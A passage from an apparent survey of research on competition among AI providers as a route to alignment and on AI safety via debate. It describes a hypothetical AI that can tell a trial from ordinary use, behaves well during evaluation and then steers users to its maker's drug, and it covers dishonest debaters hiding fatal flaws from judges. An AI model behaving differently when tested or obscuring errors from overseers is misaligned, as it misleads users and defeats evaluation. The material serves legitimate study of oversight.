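Gradwohl and colleagues also give a reason why companies might avoid commitment. In another of their examples, a regulator is deciding whether to restrict electronic cigarettes, and two lobbyists each want restrictions in some cases but not others, for their own reasons. If the lobbyists commit, the regulator always decides correctly and each lobbyist gets 0.4. If they don't, there is an equilibrium in which they say nothing useful and each gets 0.5. Both lobbyists could therefore be better off without commitment, even though a single lobbyist would gain from being able to commit.

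### What the simulations add

Collina and colleagues simulated a simple version of the contract game, in which each AI sends one message recommending an action and the user has no information of her own. They used invented tables of utilities with five AIs, and one table based on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Each AI starts with the recommendations that suit it best, and the user picks the AI that is best for her. The other AIs then take turns, and each changes its recommendations only if this would both win the user and raise its own utility. The process stops when no AI can do this.

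One of the invented tables illustrates this with three states, each with a different right action. The right action is worth 0.92 to the user and the other two are worth 0.10, while a compromise action is worth 0.78 in every state. Each of the first three AIs gets 0.95 from the right action in one state, but only 0.10 from the right action in the other two. All of them get 0.70 from the compromise.

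Suppose the states are equally likely. AI 1 would like to recommend the right action in state 1 and the compromise elsewhere, which gives the user 0.827 and AI 2 0.50. One of AI 2's two best offers is to recommend the right action in states 1 and 2 and the compromise in state 3, which gives the user 0.873 and AI 2 0.583. AI 1 could outbid AI 2 only by recommending the right action in every state, which would reduce AI 1's utility from 0.583 to 0.383, so it stops bidding. If AI 3 is also in the market, it gains from offering the right action in every state, because its utility rises from 0.30 to 0.383. The user then gets 0.92, her maximum.

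These figures assume, as the simulation does, that the user does whatever the chosen AI recommends. A rational user would sometimes do better. AI 2's offer includes the compromise only in state 3, so she could infer the state from the recommendation and take the right action herself.

The researchers also searched for the worst equilibrium for every group of AIs. The user's utility was usually above the theoretical bound and never below it. In some cases it equaled the bound, so no better general bound is possible. On the MovieLens table, bidding led to a better equilibrium than the worst one for about a quarter of the groups. In most cases they tried, adding a second AI raised the user's utility significantly.

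Theorem 6 is proved, so the simulation could not have contradicted it. The more useful result is how much a second provider helps. The film data are of little use for measuring this, because the choice of AI makes little difference to the user. The "user" has the average viewer's tastes, and the six AIs have the tastes of fans of six genres, who mostly like the same famous films. If the genres are equally likely, even the least suitable AI, recommending its own favourites, would leave her less than 0.01 worse off on a scale from 0 to 1.

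### One deployment for each user, or one for everyone

The discussion so far has assumed a single user. A company with many users can deploy its AI in two ways, and in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina and colleagues show that the difference can matter a great deal. With *personalised* deployment, the company commits to a separate conversation rule for each user, and each user sees only the rules meant for her. A chatbot that remembers its account holders could work this way. With *anonymous* deployment, the company commits to one public rule for everyone, as it does when it releases a model's weights for anyone to download. In both cases, each user picks one provider after seeing the rules on offer.

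Users may want different things, and a company's utility may now depend on what all of them do. *Weak market alignment* has two parts. First, each company's interests must split into separate parts, one for each user's action. If *U*ⱼ is company *j*'s utility, *a*ᵢ is user *i*'s action and *y* is the state, this means

|*U*ⱼ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, *y*) − (Σᵢ λⱼᵢ*F*ⱼᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) + *c*ⱼ)| ≤ εₚ,

where *F*ⱼᵢ is the part that concerns user *i* and λⱼᵢ is the weight the company gives it. Second, each user's utility must be close to a weighted sum of the parts that concern her:

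|*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) − (Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ*F*ⱼᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) + *d*ᵢ)| ≤ εᵤ.

No weight may be negative, and *c*ⱼ and *d*ᵢ are constants. A company with positive weight in a user's sum must also give positive weight to the part of its utility that concerns her. Two rival drug makers advising many doctors meet this condition exactly if each maker adds up its utility over the doctors and the makers' biases cancel for each doctor.

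*Strong market alignment* requires each company's utility to be close to a weighted sum of the users' own utilities:

|*U*ⱼ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, *y*) − (Σᵢ λⱼᵢ*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) + *c*ⱼ)| ≤ ε.

Every user must also get positive weight from at least one company. A company may care about some users more than others, but it can't prefer an action for reasons unrelated to the users. The drug makers don't qualify, because in the first section's table the maker of A gets 0.9 when the doctor correctly prescribes A and 0.5 when she correctly prescribes B, although she gets 0.7 both times. Any function of her utility must therefore differ from the maker's utility by at least 0.2 in one of those cases.

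### Why personalisation protects each user

Theorem 3.1 says that with personalised deployment and weak market alignment, user *i* gets at least

benchmark − 2εᵤ − 2εₚμᵢ

in every equilibrium, where μᵢ is the sum of *w*ⱼᵢ/λⱼᵢ over the companies that count towards her utility. The proof works one user at a time. If a company changes only the rule for user *i*, nobody else's action changes, so the parts of its utility that concern other users cancel. What remains is the single-user contract game.

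Only some of the companies have to satisfy the condition. The others can have any goals, because a company that satisfies it can win over a user whom any of them serves badly.

The μᵢ term can be a problem in a large market, where a company that cares very little about any one user has little to lose by serving her badly. Suppose two makers each spread their concern evenly over a thousand doctors, so each λⱼᵢ is 1/1000, and each *w*ⱼᵢ is 1/2. Then μᵢ is 1,000, and an εₚ of only 0.00005 lowers the guarantee by 0.1. Such an error could come from a bonus that a maker earns once half the doctors prescribe its drug, since the bonus doesn't split into separate parts for each doctor.

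The benchmark can also be low, because it counts only knowledge that the AIs share. If one AI has a patient's scans and genome and another has the scans and pharmacy records, the benchmark is an aligned AI that has only the scans. If each AI knows only about its own maker's drug, and the facts about the two drugs are unrelated, the benchmark is no better than having no AI.

In that last case, a user who can hear from all the AIs may do better by committing to a rule for her own actions. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies senders who each see a different part of the state and care only about whether the receiver chooses their option. Suppose two drugs each work for 30% of patients, independently, and each AI knows only whether its own maker's drug works for a given patient. The doctor gains 1 if she prescribes a drug that works,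 loses 1 if she prescribes one that doesn't, and gets 0 if she prescribes nothing.

If both AIs were honest, her expected utility would be 0.51, the chance that at least one drug works. But if she always prescribes whatever looks best, honesty isn't an equilibrium. Suppose the maker of B is honest, and the maker of A endorses its drug whenever it works and in 3/7 of the cases where it doesn't. Drug A then has a 50% chance of working when endorsed, which is just enough for her to prescribe it when drug B doesn't work. A's share of patients rises from 25.5% to 42%, and her expected utility falls to 0.30.

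She can prevent this by announcing that she will prescribe only a drug that is certain to work. Any false endorsement would then make all of A's endorsements uncertain, and the maker would lose its sales, so honesty becomes an equilibrium and she gets 0.51. Teja and colleagues prove that, for any prior, the receiver can choose a rule that makes honesty an equilibrium and gives her the highest possible payoff. But she has to keep her promise even when an uncertain drug is worth trying, the same difficulty as with a single AI. The proof also shows only that an honest equilibrium exists, whereas Theorem 3.1 covers every equilibrium.

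### How one public model can leave everyone uninformed

With anonymous deployment, weak market alignment is no longer enough, as Theorem 4.1 proves with a family of examples. In one, two hospitals each treat patients with an infection that has 11 equally likely strains. Each hospital gets 1 if it picks the treatment for the right strain, 0.1 if it sends the patient elsewhere and 0 if it picks the wrong treatment. A guess earns 1/11 on average, or about 0.09, so a hospital with no information about the strain sends its patients elsewhere.

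Two companies have AIs that can identify the strain. Company 1 gets 1/3 if hospital 1 treats correctly and 2/3 if hospital 2 sends its patient elsewhere, perhaps because company 1 owns the clinic that takes the patient. Company 2 has the same interests with the hospitals reversed. This satisfies weak market alignment exactly, because each hospital's utility equals what one company gets when that hospital treats correctly plus a tenth of what the other company gets when that hospital sends its patient elsewhere.

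If both AIs stay silent, both hospitals send their patients elsewhere and each company gets 2/3. If company 1 alone deployed an AI that identified the strain, both hospitals would use it. Company 1 would gain 1/3 from hospital 1 but lose 2/3 from hospital 2, so it would end up with 1/3.

Partial disclosure doesn't help either. The hospitals have the same utilities and the same information, so they respond to any public AI in the same way. If each treats its patient with probability *p*, company 1 gets at most

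*p*/3 + 2(1 − *p*)/3 = 2/3 − *p*/3.

Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and it leaves each hospital with 0.1 instead of 1. Full disclosure by both companies is also an equilibrium, since neither could then keep the hospitals uninformed. But each company gets only 1/3 from full disclosure, so both prefer silence.

Personalised deployment changes the companies' choices. Each company can now tell its favoured hospital the strain and leave the other uninformed.

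| Who informs its favoured hospital | Company 1 | Company 2 | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only company 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Both companies | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

Each company gains 1/3 by informing its favoured hospital, whatever the other company does, so both inform and both end up worse off than if neither had. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by Thisse and Vives, in which firms that can charge each customer a different price compete so hard that customers benefit.

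The benefit depends on competition. Collina and colleagues note that a single sender that can speak privately to each receiver can tailor what it discloses to exploit each one. A hospital with only one realistic supplier may therefore have good reason to prefer a public model.

### When public deployment is safe

Strong market alignment restores a guarantee for anonymous deployment if one conversation rule is best for every user. Telling every user everything is such a rule when messages are long enough. Theorem 4.3 then guarantees each user at least the benchmark minus 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight that any company in the aligned group gives her. If she were doing worse, the company that gives her the most weight could switch to the rule that is best for everyone. She would gain, no other user would lose, and the company's utility would rise because it closely follows the users' utilities.

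If conversations are short, there may be no rule that is best for everyone. A cardiologist and an oncologist with three questions each would want an AI to use its answers differently. In Theorem 4.4, the company's AI therefore uses the first round to ask who the user is, and the remaining rounds to follow the rule that suits that user best. No user gains from lying, because her true answer already leads to the best available rule for her.

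A company that serves many users with one shared rule gives up one round of conversation. Let Δ be the most any user could lose if a company replaced its best full-length rule for her with the best shared rule that is one round shorter. If the company gives *n* users equal weight, the guarantee falls by up to (*n* − 1)Δ, in addition to the loss from imperfect alignment. With a thousand users, Δ would have to be about 0.0001 to keep the (*n* − 1)Δ term to 0.1. Longer conversations reduce the value of the missing round, but Δ also includes the value of anything the company knows that its rivals don't, and more rounds don't remove that part.

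Asking users who they are wouldn't have helped the two hospitals. If company 1's AI revealed the strain only to users who said they were hospital 1, hospital 2 would also claim to be hospital 1. To treat the hospitals differently, the company needs a way to recognise them, such as an account, that doesn't rely on their word.

When someone new joins under personalised deployment, the original users keep exactly the same guarantee, even if the companies' interests in the newcomer break the alignment condition (Theorem 5.1). Under anonymous deployment, a newcomer can cause the original users to lose their guarantee (Theorem 5.2).

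The example behind Theorem 5.2 has one company and two equally likely states. The original user gets 1 if she acts correctly and 2/3 if she does nothing, and the company gets half of whatever she gets. It therefore tells her the state, and she gets 1. Then a second user with the same utilities arrives, and the company wants this one to do nothing. Its utility becomes half of what it was, plus 1/2 if the newcomer does nothing. If it discloses the state to both users, it gets 1/4. If it stays silent, both do nothing and it gets 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. The company therefore stays silent, and the original user's utility falls from 1 to 2/3 although her relationship with the company hasn't changed. The example proves that a newcomer can do harm, but because it has only one company, it gives little evidence of how often this would happen in a competitive market.

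### Whether users can tell which AI is best

All these guarantees depend on each user knowing how much utility every AI would give her. Collina and colleagues assume she learns this during an evaluation period. Their simulations calculate it exactly, and neither paper tests whether people can measure it.

Small errors in the doctor's estimates would do limited harm. Suppose her estimate for each AI is off by at most η, and her error about one AI doesn't change when another company changes its product. If her true utility were more than 2η below *V*, an aligned AI would still look better to her than the others. Any company could then get her to choose it by deploying one, and the proof of Theorem 6 would work as before. So she gets at least *V* minus the larger of 2ε and 2η.

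Reaching even a modest η takes a lot of patients. If a right prescription has a value of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.4, and an AI is right about 80% of the time, the doctor would need about 550 patients to estimate the AI's average value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. At two such decisions a week, that would take more than five years for each AI, and the company would probably have replaced it by then. A hundred such doctors could do it in three weeks by pooling their results.

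Pooling works only if the AI treats all the doctors alike. With personalised deployment, a colleague's experience, a hospital-wide trial or a public ranking may describe a different AI from the one the company gave this doctor. So although personalisation gives her a stronger guarantee in theory, it makes the guarantee's condition harder for her to meet. Even for a public model, a single ranking of all AIs can't be right for users who want different things.

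A more serious problem arises if an AI can tell a trial from ordinary use. Suppose the two makers who care twice as much about sales as about patients each build an AI that names the better drug for every trial patient, then recommends its own maker's drug to everyone afterwards. Both AIs get a perfect score in the trial, and the doctor signs with maker 1. If she keeps trusting its AI, she prescribes drug 1 to everyone and is right half the time. Maker 2 would gain nothing by making its AI honest after the trial too, because its trial score would be no higher. The market is perfectly aligned, but the doctor gets 1/2 instead of 1 because the companies compete only on how their AIs behave in the trial.

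A trial can mislead a buyer even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive. The model in Arghal and colleagues' experiment was less accurate when it earned a fee for being hired, so a buyer who had tested it with plain questions would have overestimated its accuracy.

A trial can also measure the wrong thing. An evaluator who checked only whether each answer was medically defensible would have missed the effect of the drug advertisements in the Mount Sinai experiment. To detect it, she would have needed to count how often the AI chose each company's drug when several were acceptable, and compare that with other AIs' choices for the same patients.

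The doctor can protect herself better if she keeps evaluating the AI after she signs. If she tracked her patients' results, she would soon notice an AI that recommends drug 1 to everyone, and she could drop it if the contract let her cancel. Hidden tests like those of Chen and colleagues would also help. She could still miss a slight bias. An AI that wrongly steers one extra patient in a hundred to its maker's drug reduces its value to the doctor by only 0.003 on average, and she would need about 6,000 patients to measure its value that precisely.

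## Whether real models differ in the ways the guarantees need

The single-user theorems guarantee the doctor the aligned-AI benchmark minus 2ε, so they help her only if real providers' biases offset one another well enough to keep ε small. The biases of rival drug makers plausibly do, but companies that build general-purpose AI don't compete to sell drugs. For these companies, Collina and colleagues rely on the argument that honest attempts at alignment may err in different directions.

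### When independent errors average out

The earlier figure of 254 companies comes from Proposition 3 of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. The proposition assumes that each AI's utility for any given action and state is an independent random number between 0 and 1 whose expected value is the doctor's utility.

The proof has two steps. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. For one pair and *k* companies, the chance that the average misses by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*k*ε²). But the average has to be close for every pair at once. Adding up the chances of failure over |A| actions and |Y| states gives at most 2|A||Y|e^(−2*k*ε²). This is below a chosen failure probability δ if

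*k* > ln(2|A||Y|/δ) / (2ε²).

With 100 pairs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 415 companies. Raising the number of pairs to 10,000 increases this only to 645, but halving ε quadruples the number of companies. In the doctor's choice between two drugs, getting ε below the 0.045 required in the genetic panel example would take more than 1,250 companies.

These counts allow for errors as large as the scale permits. In the case with 100 pairs, 13 companies would be enough if the errors were roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.1. So a small market isn't necessarily a problem. The argument depends much more on its other two assumptions, that the errors are independent and that they have no common direction.

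Suppose the errors still have a standard deviation of 0.1, but any two companies' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the average stays above 0.07 however many companies join, and the average misses by more than 0.1 on about 16% of pairs. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for language models that answer questions as a group. If all the models are equally correlated with one another, adding more does not necessarily bring the group's error rate to zero.

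### A bias that every provider shares

Biases in a common direction can do more damage, depending on their strength, as they did when two companies both earned money from the same new drug. Suppose two AI companies both sell advertising to the maker of drug 1, and each company's utility is 1 if the doctor prescribes the better drug, plus β if she prescribes drug 1. Everything else is the same as in the earlier two-drug example.

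If both AIs stay silent, each company gets 1/2 + β. If one AI switches to honesty, its company gets 1 + β/2. Silence is better for the company when β is above 1, meaning the company values a sale of drug 1 more than a correct prescription. Joint silence is then an equilibrium in which the doctor is right half the time, no matter how many companies share the bias.

When β is below 1, the shared bias does no harm in this example. A company that wrongly moved a patient to drug 1 would gain β and lose 1, so every equilibrium gives every patient the better drug. The theorem guarantees her only 1 − β, because the closest weighted sum has an ε of β/2. At β = 0.5, that guarantee is no better than what she gets from always prescribing drug 1.

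If we add one company that gains β when she prescribes drug 2, a weighted sum of its utility and one rival's equals the doctor's utility plus a constant. So ε is 0 and she gets the better drug in every equilibrium, even if a hundred other companies favour drug 1, because those companies can be given a weight of zero. If all the companies lean the same way, no weights can cancel the bias, because weights can't be negative. The best option is then to put all the weight on the company that leans least.

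So the doctor needs at least one provider on each side of her, and having more providers helps only because it makes this more likely.

### Fits to simulated and surveyed preferences

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted sums of AI utilities can come close to a given user's utility. In their first test, they prompted gpt-4.1-mini to judge like an everyday person with common sense and had it score 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral problems. These scores served as the user's utility function. The researchers then used another model, gpt-4.1, to reword the prompt in 100 ways, and gpt-4.1-mini scored the scenarios again under each version. These 100 "personas" represented companies that try to match the user's values but fail.

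The second test used film ratings from MovieLens. The user's utility for a film was the average rating from real viewers, and the personas were 100 versions of a prompt describing an average viewer. In both tests, the researchers used four-fifths of the items to choose non-negative weights and measured the squared error on the rest.

With all 100 personas, the best weighted sum had about 52% less squared error on ETHICS and 75% less on MovieLens than the best single persona. The typical gap between the weighted sum and the user's utility was therefore about 31% smaller on ETHICS and 50% smaller on MovieLens. When the weights also had to add up to 1, the squared error still fell by 52% and 71%. Adding more personas kept reducing the error, though by less each time.

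The tests support the condition that the theorems need, but they cast doubt on Proposition 3's explanation of how it would arise, which relies on a simple average. Simple averaging did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single persona. If the personas had erred independently around the user's utility, the average of 100 would have beaten any one of them, so they must have shared some of their error. The fitted weights did better by being selective, giving a positive weight to only about 18 personas on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens.

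The personas in these tests were all rewordings of one prompt. Collina and colleagues repeated both tests with personas that differed in substance, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst and a fan of action films, and found similar results. But every persona ran on a single company's model, as did the user on ETHICS. Differences between prompts are weak evidence of how much rival companies' products differ.

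Their third test used answers from real people and nine language models in OpinionQA, a dataset built from the Pew Research Center's surveys of American opinion. Each user was one respondent, whose utility was positive for the answer she had chosen and zero for the others. A model's utility for an answer was the probability that it gave that answer. For 50 respondents from each of four surveys, the best weighted sum of the models' utilities was consistently closer to the respondent's utility than the best single model's was, and it generally improved as the number of models grew. The dataset dates from 2023, so its models are several generations old.

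In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina and colleagues used the same dataset to test the weak and strong conditions for markets with many users. The users were demographic groups, and a group's utility for an answer was the share of its members who chose it. Weighted sums again beat both the best single model and the simple average. Across all the groupings, the hardest groups to match had errors 5% to 20% above average. Among groups defined by political ideology, the hardest was always the "very conservative" one.

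Errors were about 30–40% larger for the strong condition, which a company with one public model needs, than for the weak one, though the researchers caution that the two figures measure the fit to different targets. The bigger problem for a public model is that a user can lose up to 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight any company gives her group. For the groups defined by ideology, 1/λ for the worst-served group was about 7 with the best single model and more than 10,000 with the worst. Even with the best model, a user could lose 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 if ε were 0.05. Adding one or two models reduced 1/λ by orders of magnitude, because different models covered different groups.

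The weak condition also requires that a company's interests split into separate parts, one for each user. The researchers made this true by defining each model's utility as an average over the groups, so the test provides no evidence about whether real companies' interests split this way.

In all these tests, the researchers used the user's answers to choose the weights. The theorems allow this because they require only that suitable weights exist, not that anyone knows them. But to check her own market this way, a user would first have to write down her utility for many cases. Equal weights are the only ones she could pick without doing so, and they did badly in the persona tests.

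Another problem is that the tests measure average error, while ε is the largest error over all actions and states. A weighted sum that matched the user perfectly on 999 scenarios and missed by the full length of the scale on one would have a root-mean-square error of only 0.03. The proofs need only the average gap to be small over outcomes that arise in an equilibrium or under the aligned AI, but a small average error on a fixed list of survey questions doesn't guarantee that either. Companies influence which outcomes arise, and they would exploit any gap between their interests and the user's.

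The hardest step is inferring objectives from opinions. Surveys measure how a model responds to questions about gender or the economy, but not what its company gains when a doctor prescribes one drug rather than another. Two companies could train models with very different political opinions and still earn money from the same advertiser.

### How alike different companies' models are

Researchers have also measured how often different models fail together. Most of this work covers factual errors, which don't break the theorems even when every model shares them. If every AI is wrong about a drug's side effects, an aligned AI with the same knowledge would be wrong too, so the guarantee still holds, but against a lower benchmark. Shared knowledge even helps with joint consultation, where the proof assumes that any one company could tell the doctor everything relevant. The ideal market for her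 would have AIs with the same knowledge but different goals.

Correlated factual errors still suggest that companies using similar data and methods end up with similar models. The same process could lead those models to misjudge users' goals in the same way.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 33% and 13%. Higher accuracy raised this rate of agreement more than sharing a company did. On the first leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5 percentage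 points, and sharing a company raised it by about 2.

Models can easily share more wrong answers than random picking would predict, since some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to fail together. Even so, the finding suggests that different companies' models may become less independent as they improve.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on a task closer to values. Each model judged which of two AI responses was better, and a judgment counted as an error if it differed from the dataset's reference label. The paper converted the correlation ρ between *n* judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). The table gives the results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for such judges.

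| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the third row come from three different companies, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. At a correlation of 0.56, any number of such judges would be equivalent to at most 1.8 independent ones, while Proposition 3 requires 415.

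On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the same three judges were right only 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. A majority vote among them was right slightly less often, at 68%. This result is more relevant to market alignment than results on exam questions are. When the right answer is a matter of judgement, models that "fail" together may share a standard that differs from the one used to label the data, and competition wouldn't remove that shared bias.

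A leading model and a small open one had an error correlation of only 0.07 on RewardBench. A user who wants models that make different mistakes might therefore do better to add a weaker model than another leading one. But the mixed group's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim couldn't identify why the leading models fail together. Preference training alone doesn't seem to explain it, because it made the errors of three small open models slightly less correlated.

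Smaller studies also find that models from different developers don't necessarily make different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a judge from Google's Gemma family and the larger of two judges from Alibaba's Qwen family had more similar errors than the two Qwen judges did, although the paper had predicted that the Gemma judge's errors would differ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. At that correlation, 30 estimates are about as informative as 1.65 independent ones.

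*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, against 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user who didn't already know the answers couldn't have told which model was right. The fitted weights in the persona tests have a similar limitation, because fitting them requires the answers that the user is looking for.

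Some widely quoted figures are weaker evidence that models err alike than they appear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and because the outcome is the same for every forecaster, even unrelated forecasters have correlated errors. If half the events happened, two people who guessed independently at random with a standard deviation of 0.3 would have an error correlation of about 0.74. It is more telling that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average, because Proposition 3 assumes that errors have no such common direction.

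A similar problem affects the evidence on what models write. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that two responses to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. The original study's pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs expressing different ideas, so some excess similarity remains. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 15 models from three companies, about 80% of metaphors for time involved a river. But neither study measured how similar people's answers to the same requests are. Schaeffer and colleagues also found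 that changing the prompt makes responses more varied, so similar default answers don't show that models can't give different ones.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compared error patterns over 62 tasks. Eight of the models had very similar patterns, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. These two also performed best, so higher accuracy doesn't always bring more similar errors. The similarity between two companies' models seems to depend heavily on the task, so a measurement from one field may not hold in another.

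None of these studies measures how each company's interests differ from the user's over the choices she actually makes, which is the quantity in the theorems. Collina and colleagues list auditing existing sets of models as an open problem. One approach would be to extend the earlier check for slanted drug recommendations to the whole market, recording which company profits from the drugs each AI favours and whether any slants point in opposite directions.

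## Debate between AIs before a judge

So far, competition has helped the doctor only when the companies' interests happened to pull in different directions. Debate builds the opposition into the rules. Two AIs argue against each other, a judge picks a winner, and only winning earns a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AIs on questions that are too hard for people to judge unaided. Their game has five steps:

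1. Both AIs see the same question.
2. Each AI states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave her the more useful true information.
5. One AI wins and the other loses, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take an AI's answer without hearing a debate.

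### Narrowing a claim to one fact

Suppose a doctor asks how many of the 1,024 patients in a trial recovered on drug A. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, have all the records, but the doctor has time to read only one. The true number is 612, and Alice says 613.

The rules require Alice to split her claim in two. She says that 300 of the first 512 patients recovered and 313 of the rest. If the total is false, at least one of the two figures must be false. Bob knows that only 312 of the second group recovered, so he challenges that figure, and Alice must split it again. After ten splits, she is left claiming that one particular patient recovered when that patient didn't. The doctor reads the patient's record and sees that the claim is false, so Bob wins.

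If Alice had said 612, she could have given true figures at every split, and Bob would have lost whichever one he challenged. So she does best by telling the truth at the start. The doctor has to check only ten sums and one record, and a trial with a million patients would add only ten more splits. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.

"AI safety via debate" proves that if two AIs, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, a debate of reasonable length can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single statement from one AI, a judge can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. In a debate, Alice's statement must also survive every reply Bob could make, his reply must survive every answer from her, and so on.

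The hope that debate will work in practice rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is true in the trial example, because Bob only has to compare Alice's figures with his own. Irving and colleagues say that whether it's true elsewhere is an empirical question. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two competing AIs chose which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The AIs could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about what a pixel showed. Irving and colleagues note that debate needs evidence of this kind, because two AIs can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows the judge the coin.

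### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob won because he could tell which of Alice's figures was false. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests with human debaters in which the honest debater often couldn't do this. A dishonest debater could give a long argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

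*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. A computer can quickly show that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors, but no known method finds the factors quickly. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is actually the product of two secret primes of similar size. She argues that it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which. To expose the error by guessing, he would have to pick the correct half about 1,000 times in a row as the range is repeatedly halved.

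Alice doesn't know where the error is either, and she doesn't need to. The judge could refuse to believe any argument whose steps Bob can't check, but that would mean rejecting true arguments of the same form too.

### Writing out every step

One response is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) develops protocols based on this idea. They are "doubly efficient" because they limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

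The guarantee is that the honest debater wins more often than not, whichever side it is on and however much computing power its opponent has. The honest debater needs to do only a little more work than solving the problem alone would take. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument gets. For example, if an AI drafts a contract, a person might have to check only a few sentences, whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand. The guarantee also holds when human judgements are partly random, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable.

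Alice couldn't use her trick with the prime number under this requirement, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor. But it also rules out many honest arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long for any AI to write. For example, an AI that learned to recognise a disease from millions of scans might be unable to write out a justification for its diagnosis that a person could check.

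### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the splitting but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into parts, and Bob gives probabilities for the parts.
3. Alice picks one part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
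4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with that part, until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

At each level except the last, Bob's error is the difference between his probability for a claim and the probability implied by those he gives its parts. At the last level, it is the difference between his probability and the human judgement. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she didn't. She also gets a reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability.

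Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is usually off by only 0.1. If she hides the error the same way at the next level, his estimate is usually off by only 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

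The guarantee for honest arguments depends on *stability*, which limits how much small doubts about an argument's parts can affect its conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most *e*, the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most ρ*e*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument with ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step would make the argument fail every time if the errors never coincided.

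With *d* levels of splitting, an honest Alice who knows the answers to all the parts and has a stable argument can expect at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). Against any strategy of hers, Bob can hold her expected payoff to

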